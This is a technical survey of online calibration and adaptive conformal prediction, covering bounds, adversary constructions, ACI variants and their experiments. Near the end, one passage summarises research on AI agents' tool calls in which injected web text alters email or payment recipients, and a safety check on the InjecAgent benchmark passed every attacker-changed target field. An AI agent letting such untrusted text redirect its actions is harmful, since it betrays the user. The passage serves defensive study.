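If the grid stays the same, more rounds reduce the error only up to a point. V'yugin proves that if a forecaster's values always lie at least Δ apart, there is some sequence on which its average error keeps returning to Δ/4 or more. For Hart's 100 values, Δ/4 is 0.0025.

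The proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct one, and there are too many strategies to search. If each forecast may depend on all the past weather, a game with ten rounds and 100 forecast values has 100^1023 deterministic strategies. Other proofs gave explicit procedures. Dean Foster published one in 1999 that uses Blackwell's method, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Each entry in the list of payoffs records the gap at one forecast value, and the forecaster steers the average payoffs towards zero.

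### Forecasts of rare failures

An average calibration error of 0.01 is small compared with a 30% chance of rain but large compared with a 0.1% chance that a system fails. Hart's smallest forecast value is 0.5%, five times that chance of failure. Adding 0.1% to the grid barely changes the bound and does not solve the problem, because a forecaster who announces 0.1% in all million rounds predicts 1,000 failures, while a calibration error of 10,000 allows anywhere from 0 to 11,000.

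The gap may also be concentrated in a few rounds. If the forecaster announces 0.1% in only 10,000 of the million rounds, and the system fails in every one of them, the gap at that value is 9,990. The bound allows this if the other forecasts are almost exactly right.

Reducing the bound to 0.0001 per round, a tenth of the failure chance, takes 10,000 forecast values and a trillion rounds. A million rounds would be ample if the failures were independent and always had the same probability, since the failure count would have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. The bound needs more rounds because it covers every sequence.

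### The best possible rate

For more than two decades, researchers knew only that the best possible calibration error lay between √T and T^(2/3). The lower bound comes from an adversary that tosses a fair coin in each round to decide whether it rains. The forecaster can do no better than announce 50% every time, and over a million rounds the number of rainy rounds differs from the predicted 500,000 by about 400 on average.

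A stronger lower bound needs a cleverer adversary, because a forecaster can reduce its calibration error by announcing probabilities it knows are wrong. Suppose the adversary divides a million rounds into 100 blocks of 10,000, with a 1% chance of rain in the first block, 2% in the second and so on up to 100%. A forecaster that announces the true probability in each block has an error of about 3,100. A forecaster that announces 50.5% in every round has an error of about 330, because the errors from the dry early blocks and the wet late ones cancel.

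Qiao and Valiant found a way for the adversary to punish this. After a quarter of the rounds, the forecaster who always announces 50.5% has predicted about 126,000 rainy rounds, but fewer than 63,000 have occurred. If the adversary makes every later round dry, the gap can only grow. Qiao and Valiant call this strategy early stopping, and it works whenever the calibration error is large at some point in the game. At least half of the error comes either from surpluses of rain, which the adversary can preserve by making every later round rainy, or from shortages, which it can preserve by making every later round dry.

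The forecaster can also cover up old errors. If it rained too often on the 50% forecasts, the forecaster can announce 50% in later rounds that it knows will be dry, until the surplus is gone. The adversary counters this by sidestepping. After a surplus of rain at 50%, it moves to a 75% chance of rain, where further 50% forecasts would only enlarge the surplus. After a shortage, it moves to 25%. But each move halves the range of safe probabilities. After about 20 moves in a game of a million rounds, the remaining probabilities are so close together that the forecaster can use one value for all of them. The adversary therefore has to go back at times and let the forecaster repair some old errors.

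Qiao and Valiant capture this trade-off in a board game, the sign-preservation game. The board is a row of empty cells, each of which stands for a chance of rain, from low on the left to high on the right. One player, the pointer, acts for the adversary, and the other, the labeler, acts for the forecaster. In each turn:

1. The pointer chooses an empty cell, which corresponds to a block of rounds with that chance of rain.
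2. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the cell. A plus stands for a surplus of rain over the forecasts in that block, and a minus for a shortage.
3. The move wipes out every plus to the right of the chosen cell and every minus to its left. A plus at 50% disappears when the pointer chooses 30%, for instance, because the forecaster can now announce 50% in rounds that are mostly dry.

The pointer tries to end the game with as many signs on the board as possible, while the labeler tries to leave as few as possible. On a board with three cells, the pointer starts in the middle, then moves right after a plus and left after a minus, and both signs survive. On 255 cells, the pointer can play eight turns this way without losing a sign. In longer games it loses some. If each cell of the 255-cell board contains another such board, there are 65,025 cells, and at least 20 signs survive 64 turns. Repeating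 this nesting gives a lower bound of order T^0.528 on the calibration error.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, showed that the game can also help the forecaster. In their variant, the pointer may return to a cell whose sign has disappeared, and a good strategy for the labeler now yields a forecaster, while a good strategy for the pointer still yields an adversary. The forecaster simulates many such games and uses the labeler's sign in each cell to decide whether to announce slightly less or slightly more than the true chance of rain. This causes a small error in a direction that later rounds are likely to cancel.

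The labeler in this construction treats the left and right halves of the board separately. When the pointer moves to the right half, all the minuses in the left half vanish. The labeler can then place more minuses on the right, which limits the number of pluses there. Dagan and colleagues prove that with n cells and n turns, the number of surviving signs is at most of order n^(1−ε) for some constant ε above zero, so the forecaster's calibration error is at most of order T^(2/3−ε/18), the first improvement on T^(2/3). They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389 with an oblivious adversary, whereas Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to react to the forecasts.

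Dagan and colleagues did not compute ε, and their proof relies on the minimax theorem, so it gives no practical procedure. In July 2026, Zhang supplied an algorithm that replaces the unknown chance of rain with an estimate and uses Blackwell's method to control the resulting error. Its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, which theorists count as efficient, but for a million rounds that is about 10^22 steps. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for the labeler in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* and obtained an exponent of about 0.66294, the first explicit one below 2/3.

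| Source | Kind of bound | Exponent | T^exponent for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | upper | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | upper | 0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | lower | 0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant | lower | 0.528 | 1,470 |
| Fair coin | lower | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the effect of the exponents. The upper bound has fallen very little, and the true exponent could lie between 0.54389 and 0.66294. Even at the lower exponent, a total calibration error of 1,830 over a million rounds would average 0.0018 per round, which is larger than a failure probability of 0.001 (0.1%).

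### Smooth calibration

The calibration error treats 50% and 50.0001% as unrelated forecasts. Suppose it rains in exactly half of a million rounds. A forecaster who announces 50% every time has a calibration error of zero. If the forecaster instead adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every value occurs only once, so each round contributes about one half and the error rises to about 500,000.

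Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study a measure without this defect. Write x_t for the weather in round t, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and p_t for the forecast. A weight function f gives every forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two values may differ by no more than the values themselves do. Then

smooth calibration error = maximum over all such f of [f(p_1) × (x_1 − p_1) + … + f(p_T) × (x_T − p_T)].

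Neighbouring forecasts get nearly the same weight, so a surplus of rain at one value cancels a shortage at a nearby value. In the example, the tiny additions hardly change the error.

Deterministic forecasters can do well by this standard. V'yugin's adversary makes it rain after a forecast of 49.9% and keeps it dry after one of 50%, so a forecaster who hovers around 50% makes errors that almost cancel. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic procedure whose forecasts over T rounds always differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by a total of at most 2√T + 1. Over a million rounds that is 2,001, or about 0.002 per round.

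Until November 2026, the best possible rate for smooth calibration was known only to lie between order T^(1/3) and order √T. Fair coin tosses do not prove a √T lower bound, because a forecaster can compensate for a past surplus of rain by shifting its forecasts slightly above 50%, which adds very little to the smooth error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes these shifts add more. It raises the chance of rain above 50% when there has been more rain than forecast and lowers it below 50% when there has been less. To compensate for a surplus, the forecaster must then forecast even more than the raised chance. As a result, it rains less often than forecast when forecasts are high and more often than forecast when they are low, and both errors add to the smooth error through the weight function f(p) = 1/2 − p. If the surplus or shortage still reaches √T/3, the adversary stops early to preserve it.

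Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155 against this adversary, or about 58 after a million rounds. The exact order of growth is √T. The result also holds for oblivious adversaries. Ji and Gu developed some of the proof ideas with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

### Passing the test without knowledge

Hart's forecaster becomes calibrated without any knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Vohra conclude in their 2011 survey that calibration alone is not enough to distinguish such a forecaster from one who knows the true probabilities.

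If dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one. A forecaster who announces 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy one is not calibrated, yet those forecasts are far more informative than a constant 50%. Similarly, if 300 of 10,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful, a filter that assigns each request a 3% probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which to block.

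Scoring forecasters by calibration error can reward deliberately wrong forecasts. If it has rained on more than half of the days given a 50% forecast, a forecaster can improve the overall score by announcing 50% before a day that is sure to be dry, but this misleads anyone planning for that day.

Stricter tests also compare forecasts with outcomes on parts of the sequence, such as all even-numbered days or all days that follow two dry ones. If the weather alternated between two dry days and two rainy days, a constant 50% forecast would pass the check on even-numbered days but fail the check on days that follow two dry ones, because those days would always be rainy. But Foster and Vohra report that for any countable list of such checks, some randomised forecaster passes them all in the long run on every sequence. The list may include every check that a computer program can carry out.

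A theorem by Alvaro Sandroni is more general still. It covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of rounds and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows only the test can also pass it with a probability of at least 95% on every sequence. The proof swaps the order of play, as Hart's does. A forecaster who knew the probabilities generating the sequence could announce them and pass, so by a minimax theorem one randomised strategy does as well against every possible sequence. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

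*Calibeating*, by Foster and Hart, argues for identifying expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. This score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among rounds with the same forecast. If dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain and one who is always right both have a calibration score of zero, but the first has a refinement score of 0.25 and the second has a refinement score of zero.

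The Brier score is more useful for comparing forecasters than for certifying one. If the chance of rain is always 50%, a forecaster who knows this has a Brier score of 0.25. A test that required a lower score would fail that forecaster, so Sandroni's theorem does not apply to it.

### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Calibrated forecasts are still useful, because anyone who acts on them can take each value at face value on average. Suppose a filter's operator assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a harmless request and a loss of 4 to allowing a harmful one. If a request is harmful with probability p, the expected loss is 4p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it, so the operator should block whenever p is above 20%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster announces 5% for 9,000 requests and 60% for another 1,000, the operator should allow the first group and block the second. The total loss is then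 2,200, compared with 4,200 for allowing every request and 8,950 for blocking every request.

- The operator allows the 9,000 requests. 450 of them are harmful, at a cost of 1,800.
- The operator blocks the 1,000 requests. 400 of them are harmless, at a cost of 400.

The total loss of 2,200 is exactly what the forecasts implied. The operator also has no swap regret, because the opposite action would have led to a larger loss in either group. If the forecaster had announced the overall frequency of 10.5% every time, the operator would have allowed everything and the loss would have been 4,200, again as the forecasts implied. Calibration therefore ensures that the total loss matches the forecasts, but not that it is low.

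The operator doesn't need full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers decision calibration, which requires forecasts to match the outcomes on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. In the example, the forecasts would have to be right on average over the cases the operator allows and, separately, over the cases it blocks. The paper proves that acting as if such forecasts were true is minimax optimal, meaning no other policy has a better worst case over all the true probabilities consistent with this condition. The theorem treats the cases as random draws, but the sums in the example are valid for any sequence.

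When forecasts are only approximately calibrated, the operator's actual cost can differ from the implied cost by up to 4 times the calibration error, because each unexpected harmful request that the filter lets through costs 4. An error of 10,000 over a million rounds averages 0.01 per round, so the difference is at most 0.04 per round. The forecasts also have to be precise enough for the decision. If a harmful request that gets through costs 10,000 instead of 4, the operator should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.01%, and an average error of 0.01 is a hundred times that threshold.

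## Adaptive conformal inference

An adversary can make any forecaster's calibration error grow faster than √T, partly because the forecaster must be calibrated at each forecast value separately. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) outputs prediction sets and controls only the share of rounds in which the set misses the true answer. The number of misses stays within a fixed distance of its target on every sequence, however long.

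### Sets built from past scores

ACI builds on ordinary conformal prediction, which turns the output of any predictive model into a prediction set. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and its operator wants sets that contain the true demand 90% of the time.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is the distance between the two.
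2. Take n past cases that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of the true answer in each.
3. Find the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is the smallest whole number for which k/(n + 1) is at least 90%.
4. For the new case, include every candidate whose score is no larger than that.

With 99 past cases, k is 90. If the 90th smallest past error is 40 megawatts, the set contains every value within 40 megawatts of the forecast. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the ranking argument from the first section shows that the set contains the true demand with probability exactly 90%. For other values of n, the probability lies between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine past cases, k exceeds n and the method has to output every possible answer. Avoiding this with a 99.9% target requires at least 999 cases.

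The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but the size of the sets does. A model that is often wrong by hundreds of megawatts gets intervals hundreds of megawatts wide. The size also depends on the choice of score. In classification, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to a label, and the set then contains every label with a high enough probability. Conformalised quantile regression estimates a lower and an upper limit for each case and scores an answer by how far it falls outside them, which makes the sets wider for cases that are harder to predict.

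### The working level

If demand becomes more erratic, the 90% quantile of the old scores may cover only 80% of new cases. A higher quantile, perhaps the 96% one, would then restore 90% coverage. Nobody knows in advance which quantile is right, and the answer can change from day to day. Gibbs and Candès therefore replace the fixed 10% with a working level α_t, so that the set in round t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. After each round, the level changes according to the rule

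α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, ACI outputs the full set, and if it rises above 1, ACI outputs the empty set.

### Why the error rate converges

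The proof first shows that the level cannot drift far, and then adds up the updates.

1. Each update moves the level by less than γ, because α − err_t lies strictly between −1 and 1.
2. When the level is below 0, the full set cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. The level can therefore only become negative by a single step from 0 or above, and it never falls below −γ. Likewise, the empty set always misses, so the level never rises above 1 + γ.
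3. Adding up all T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses). Rearranged, the number of misses minus αT equals (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.
4. Step 2 limits the difference between α_1 and α_{T+1} to max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ. Dividing by Tγ gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

For α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so the error rate lies between about 8.2% and 11.8%. The upper limit is looser than the lower one. The level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so by step 3, the number of misses can exceed the target of 1,000 by at most 21, but it can fall short by up to 181. Neither number grows with T, so after a million rounds the error rate is within 0.02 percentage points of 10%.

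The proof makes no assumptions about the data, the model or the scores. The upper limit on errors relies only on being able to output the full set, and the lower limit on being able to output the empty set. ACI doesn't need to randomise, unlike the filter and the forecaster in the earlier sections. An adversary who knows the level exactly can cause misses, but each miss moves ACI closer to outputting the full set.

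Suppose the adversary can always produce an answer with a higher score than any before. If the level starts at 0.1, the adversary causes 23 misses in a row, which lower it to −0.0035. ACI then outputs the full set for seven rounds, until the level returns to 0. From then on, the adversary causes a miss in one round of every ten, and ACI outputs the full set in the other nine. The error rate converges to 10%, but every set is either wrong or uninformative. Even a predictor that ignores the data can meet the target this way.

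On easier data, most of the allowance in the bound covers the time ACI needs to find the right level. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified case in which the best level α* never changes and each update uses the average error instead of the random one. The gap between the level and α* then shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the total number of misses differs from the target by |α_1 − α*|/γ. With γ = 0.005, a starting level of 0.1 and a best level of 0.02, ACI makes 16 extra misses. They conclude that nobody can improve the bound much without knowing a good starting level.

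### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on stock volatility, which they measured as the square of the day's return. Each day they fitted GARCH(1,1) to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. This standard model predicts volatility from the previous day's volatility and the previous prediction. The score was the forecast error divided by the forecast, and they computed quantiles from the 1,250 most recent scores. They targeted 90% coverage and set γ to 0.005. The comparison method kept the level at 0.1 throughout. They calculated coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years.

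For comparison, they simulated sequences in which each day had an independent 10% chance of being a miss. Over 500 days, the coverage of these sequences has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. On the four stocks they displayed, ACI's coverage stayed within the range of the simulated sequences, including for Fannie Mae through the 2008 crisis, when the fixed level failed. ACI also did well on the other eight price series. But a 500-day window can hide a cluster of errors, such as 20 misses in a row at the start of a crash.

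When Gibbs and Candès switched to a score that doesn't divide the error by the forecast, ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90%. Errors in volatility forecasts are larger in turbulent periods, so the undivided scores change more over time and the best level moves further. A larger step size partly made up for this. The long-run guarantee is the same for both scores.

Their other dataset came from the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* had used conformalised quantile regression on election night to predict vote totals in counties that had not finished counting. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of that method to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from each county's previous Democratic vote and its demographics, such as age, income and education. They ordered the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone.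 They began predicting after the first 500 counties.

Over moving windows of 300 counties, coverage with a fixed level dropped well below 90% when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%. However, the order of the counties was reconstructed, and real results also arrive later from large cities than from rural areas.

### Choosing the step size

The bound improves as γ grows, but the sets become more erratic. For α = α_1 = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds:

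| Step size γ | Bound on the gap in error rate | Limit on misses above target | Misses in a row, from level 0.1, that lead to the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.180 | 201 | 223 |
| 0.005 | 0.018 | 21 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.0019 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |

Setting γ = 0.5 gives the tightest guarantee in the table, but a single miss then makes ACI output the full set for the next seven rounds. With γ = 0.0005, the sets hardly change, and ACI behaves much like a method with a fixed level. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still following the shifts in their data. Their experiments therefore don't show how ACI performs when the user has to choose γ without seeing such data.

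They also derive a recommendation for γ under extra assumptions. The environment moves at random between hidden states, each state has its own best level, and the scoring rule and its quantiles never change. In the ideal case where those quantiles are exactly right in every state, the average squared difference between the actual miss probability and the target is at most

((1 + γ)/γ) × (average change in the best level per round) + γ/2.

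The first term comes from reacting too slowly and the second from reacting to noise. Their sum is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the average change, so a step size of 0.005 is optimal when the best level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per round. The bound is then about 0.005, which corresponds to a typical difference of up to 7 percentage points. This difference is large compared with a target of 10%, and the bound is much weaker than the long-run guarantee of 0.018 over 10,000 rounds.

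Bastani and colleagues raised a related criticism: ACI may reach the right error rate without ever finding the right level, by moving between levels that are too high and too low so that the errors cancel. Gibbs and Candès (2023) call this criticism natural in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

### Running several step sizes at once

The 2023 paper removes the need to choose a single step size. Its method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), runs eight copies of ACI side by side, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128, and combines them much as Hedge combines rules.

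Comparing the copies requires a loss. Let β_t be the highest level at which the set in round t would still have contained the true answer. For a target of 10%, if a copy's level is above β_t, its set missed and the loss is 0.9 times the difference. If its level is below β_t, its set was larger than necessary and the loss is 0.1 times the difference. This is the pinball loss, and the original ACI update is online gradient descent on it with a constant step size.

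After each round, DtACI updates the copies' weights by the Hedge rule, with learning rate η, and then spreads a small share σ of the total weight evenly over the copies. Without this last step, a copy that did badly for a long time would have almost no weight left when conditions changed in its favour. DtACI outputs either one copy's level, picked at random according to the weights, or the weighted average of all the copies' levels, and the two gave nearly identical results.

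Gibbs and Candès prove a regret bound for DtACI on every interval of a chosen length, which is 500 rounds in their experiments. The bound compares DtACI with any changing sequence of levels, and it is smaller when that sequence changes less. The learner doesn't need to know how quickly conditions change, as it would to choose γ for ACI.

In exchange, DtACI loses the simple long-run guarantee. The error rate provably converges to α if η and σ shrink to zero over time, but shrinking them gives more weight to old data and makes the method slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend constant values, which left only a small bias in the examples they examined. With these values and a target of 10%, their theorem's bound on the bias is far above 1, so the bound doesn't constrain the error rate.

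They also simulated data whose average stayed constant, drifted slowly, or jumped back and forth by amounts that were small at first, then twenty times larger, then small again. They compared DtACI with AgACI, which also combines several step sizes but weights old and recent rounds about equally. AgACI was slightly better on the constant data, and the two were nearly identical on the drifting data. On the jumping data, AgACI was slow to raise its step size when the jumps grew and didn't lower it when they shrank.

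Adaptation can also be delayed because some of the past scores come from an outdated model. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute all the scores in the current window with the newest model in every round, then apply an ACI-type update. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target. The method is fast enough only for models such as kernel ridge regression, for which a formula gives the effect of leaving out one data point without refitting.

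### Steps that shrink

A constant step size has a drawback even when the data are i.i.d. and nothing needs tracking. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a version of ACI that adjusts the cutoff for the scores directly. The set contains every answer with a score of at most q_t, and

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

They prove that with a constant step, i.i.d. data, scores between 0 and some maximum B, a fixed model, and a rational α (such as 0.1), the method outputs sets with 0% coverage infinitely often and sets with 100% coverage infinitely often. This happens because a fixed number of consecutive misses is enough to push the cutoff from its lowest value to B, and in an endless sequence, a long enough run of unusually high scores keeps occurring by chance.

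If the steps shrink over time, single misses matter less and less. The long-run guarantee survives in a weaker form. Each round's err_t − α equals the change in the cutoff divided by that round's step, and the cutoff always stays in a range of width B + η_1. As the steps never increase, dividing by them magnifies the changes by at most 1/η_T, and summing over the rounds gives

|average error − α| ≤ (B + η_1) / (η_T × T).

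For scores between 0 and 1 and steps of t^(−0.6), this bound is about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.002 for a constant step of 0.05. But with the decaying steps, q_t converges to the correct cutoff if the data are i.i.d. and there is only one such cutoff. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, the miss probability in each round converges to α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared these two step sizes on 45,312 measurements of electricity demand in New South Wales and on 50,000 shuffled photographs from the image classification dataset ImageNet. They held out part of each dataset to estimate the true coverage of each round's prediction set. Both methods reached 90% coverage over the whole sequence. From round to round, coverage stayed close to 90% with shrinking steps but kept oscillating with the constant step.

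Over moving windows of 1,000 rounds, however, the constant step's coverage varied less. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After several misses in a row, which can happen by chance even with ideal sets, the constant-step method outputs an overly wide set, which ensures a hit. Steady coverage can therefore result from worse predictions.

Small steps adapt slowly when conditions change suddenly. A more general version of the theorem allows the step size to increase again whenever the operator suspects a shift. The guarantee still holds in the long run if these increases are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly.

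The latest result, from Gui and colleagues, is a better way to combine the two aims than shrinking the steps. They add up the differences between the actual miss probability and α over T rounds of i.i.d. data. With steps proportional to t^(−0.6), and some conditions on the scores, this sum grows like T^0.7, or about 16,000 over a million rounds if constant factors are left out. With ordinary conformal prediction it grows like √T, or 1,000, but there is no guarantee on arbitrary sequences. Gui and colleagues achieve both the √T growth and a guarantee on arbitrary sequences by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the count of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. This works as long as the permitted gap in the error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

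### Losses other than a miss

A miss by a prediction set is not always what matters. A robot crossing a busy square has to avoid people, and an error about a pedestrian 50 metres away is harmless. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the ACI update to the decision itself. A number λ_t sets how aggressive the decision is, the decision leads to a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and

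λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the average loss that the operator will accept. Taking λ_t as the working level and ℓ_t as the miss indicator gives back ACI.

A general decision problem has no full set, so the theorem has to assume a substitute. Lekeufack and colleagues require the decisions to be "eventually safe". This means that there is some cautious value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever happens. Then λ can never fall more than Kη below λ_safe, and summing the updates as before gives

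average loss after t rounds ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

With η = 0.1, K = 20 and λ starting 1 above the safe value, the average loss over 10,000 rounds exceeds ε by at most 0.003. The bound covers only the average, so controlling the worst losses takes other methods.

Whether a safe value exists depends on the application. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a university plaza among pedestrians whose paths came from a drone video. They compared their controller with a planner that used ACI to build sets of the pedestrians' possible future positions and avoided those sets.

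| Planner | Time to reach the goal (seconds) | Collision | Smallest distance to a person (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| ACI, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 | yes | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 |
| Controller, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 | no | 1.12 to 1.27 |
| Always cautious | never arrived | no | 2.27 |

The ACI planner failed partly because ACI sometimes output the full set, which can never be wrong as a prediction but left the robot no path that avoided it. The robot then stopped, which wasn't safe because pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The test used one scene with one starting point, and the pedestrians in the video couldn't react to the robot, so the results provide little evidence of how often either planner would collide elsewhere.

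In a simulated factory, the controller adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt to keep a robot's rate of failed grasps at or below 5%. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, it did about as well as a method that knew the ideal speed from the start. Slowing the belt reliably reduced failures, so a safe setting was available.

### Gradient equilibrium

The argument behind ACI works for many other quantities. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, consider any learner that adjusts a setting θ by gradient descent with a constant step size η. Summing the updates over T rounds gives

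average gradient = (θ_1 − θ_{T+1}) / (ηT).

If θ stays bounded, or at least grows more slowly than T, the average gradient goes to zero, a state called gradient equilibrium. This means that the error rate converges to its target under the pinball loss, and that the average difference between forecast and outcome goes to zero under the squared error.

Suppose a model predicts how many days each hospital patient will stay and is never off by more than 10 days. The hospital adds a correction θ, which starts at 0, to each forecast. After each patient leaves, it moves θ by one tenth of the corrected forecast's error. θ is always a weighted average of 0 and the model's past errors, so it stays between −10 and 10. After 10,000 patients, the average corrected forecast differs from the average stay by at most 10/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.01 days, even if the patient population changes completely. Angelopoulos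 and colleagues applied the same idea to data from a Boston hospital, with separate corrections by ethnicity and by marital status. They also show that, in two-player contests, the win rate that Elo ratings predict for each player matches the player's actual win rate in the long run.

In ACI, the full set keeps the level bounded. The general theory instead requires the losses to be what Angelopoulos and colleagues call restorative, meaning that once θ is far enough from 0, the gradient must not push it further away. Squared error meets this condition if the outcomes are bounded.

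Neither gradient equilibrium nor small regret implies the other. Suppose the loss is |θ| in every round, so 0 is always the best choice. A learner whose θ is positive and shrinks towards 0 has vanishing regret per round, but its gradient stays at 1. A learner that alternates between 1 and −1 has an average gradient of zero but a regret of 1 per round. The second learner resembles ACI when it swings between sets that are too large and sets that are too small.

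*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) connects gradient equilibrium to Blackwell's problem of steering an average payoff into a chosen region, which dates from near the origins of online learning.

Equilibrium can become impossible when the learner's choices are restricted. Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the operator limits every prediction set to three because the staff who use it can't work with more. If the adversary picks the true label at random, any method misses in at least 70% of rounds on average, and no update rule can bring that down to 10%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium*, prove that equilibrium can be impossible even when the constraints are simple and change slowly. They recover it by limiting what the adversary can do within each short window of rounds, and they give an algorithm for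 when every window leaves the learner some room to spare.

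## Stronger guarantees than a correct overall average

On any sequence, ACI with a 10% target misses close to 10% of the time, but so does a predictor that doesn't use the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that outputs the full set in the first 90% of rounds and the empty set in the last 10%. Over 10,000 rounds it misses exactly 1,000 times. If the predictor instead repeats nine full sets and one empty set, its error rate also stays near 10% throughout.

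Methods that do learn from data can drift towards this behaviour. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) ran DtACI, the method from the previous section that combines several copies of ACI, on ten years of American Express share prices with a 95% coverage target. Its prediction sets covered the true price on 95.6% of days, but on at least one day in ten the set included every possible price. Liu and colleagues call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and always report the size of the sets with it.

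### Misses on the inputs that matter

A predictor can also give informative sets and still make all its misses where they are most dangerous. Suppose a hospital model forecasts how long each emergency patient can safely wait, and the prediction set contains every time within some cutoff of the forecast. Every tenth patient is critical. The forecast is off by one hour for routine patients and by five hours for critical ones. The hospital adjusts the cutoff by the ACI rule with a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, starting at two hours. The sets cover the first nine patients, which lowers the cutoff by a total of 0.045 hours. They miss the tenth, who is critical, and this raises the cutoff by 0.045 hours, back to two. The cycle then repeats, so the cutoff stays between 1.955 and 2 hours. After 10,000 patients the error rate is exactly 10%, and the sets have missed all 1,000 critical patients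 and no one else.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found the same problem in the tool calls of AI agents. A tool call is a command with several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text that the agent reads on a web page may influence the body but should never change the recipient. A violation occurs when such untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safety check lets the field through. Existing methods tune the check to keep the average violation rate over all fields within a set limit. But if a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, an average of 1% allows a violation rate of up to 1%/p within that type. Target fields, which determine where a message or payment goes, made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a 1% limit allows violations in up to about 8% of them.

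On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text that agents read, a check with a 10% budget had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%. However, it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

### Regret on the pinball loss

DtACI compares its copies using the pinball loss, which penalises sets that are too large as well as sets that miss. For a cutoff q, a true answer with score S and a 10% target miss rate, the loss is 0.9 × (S − q) after a miss and 0.1 × (q − S) after a hit. A fixed cutoff with the lowest total loss covers about 90% of the scores.

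This loss penalizes the predictor that ignores the data. Suppose scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but every score is 0.5. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 then has no loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the predictor uses a cutoff of 1 in 9,000 rounds, losing 0.05 each time, and a cutoff of 0 in the other 1,000, losing 0.45 each time. Its regret is 900 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Online gradient descent with a well-chosen step size has a regret of at most 90 over the same number of rounds, for any scores in this range.

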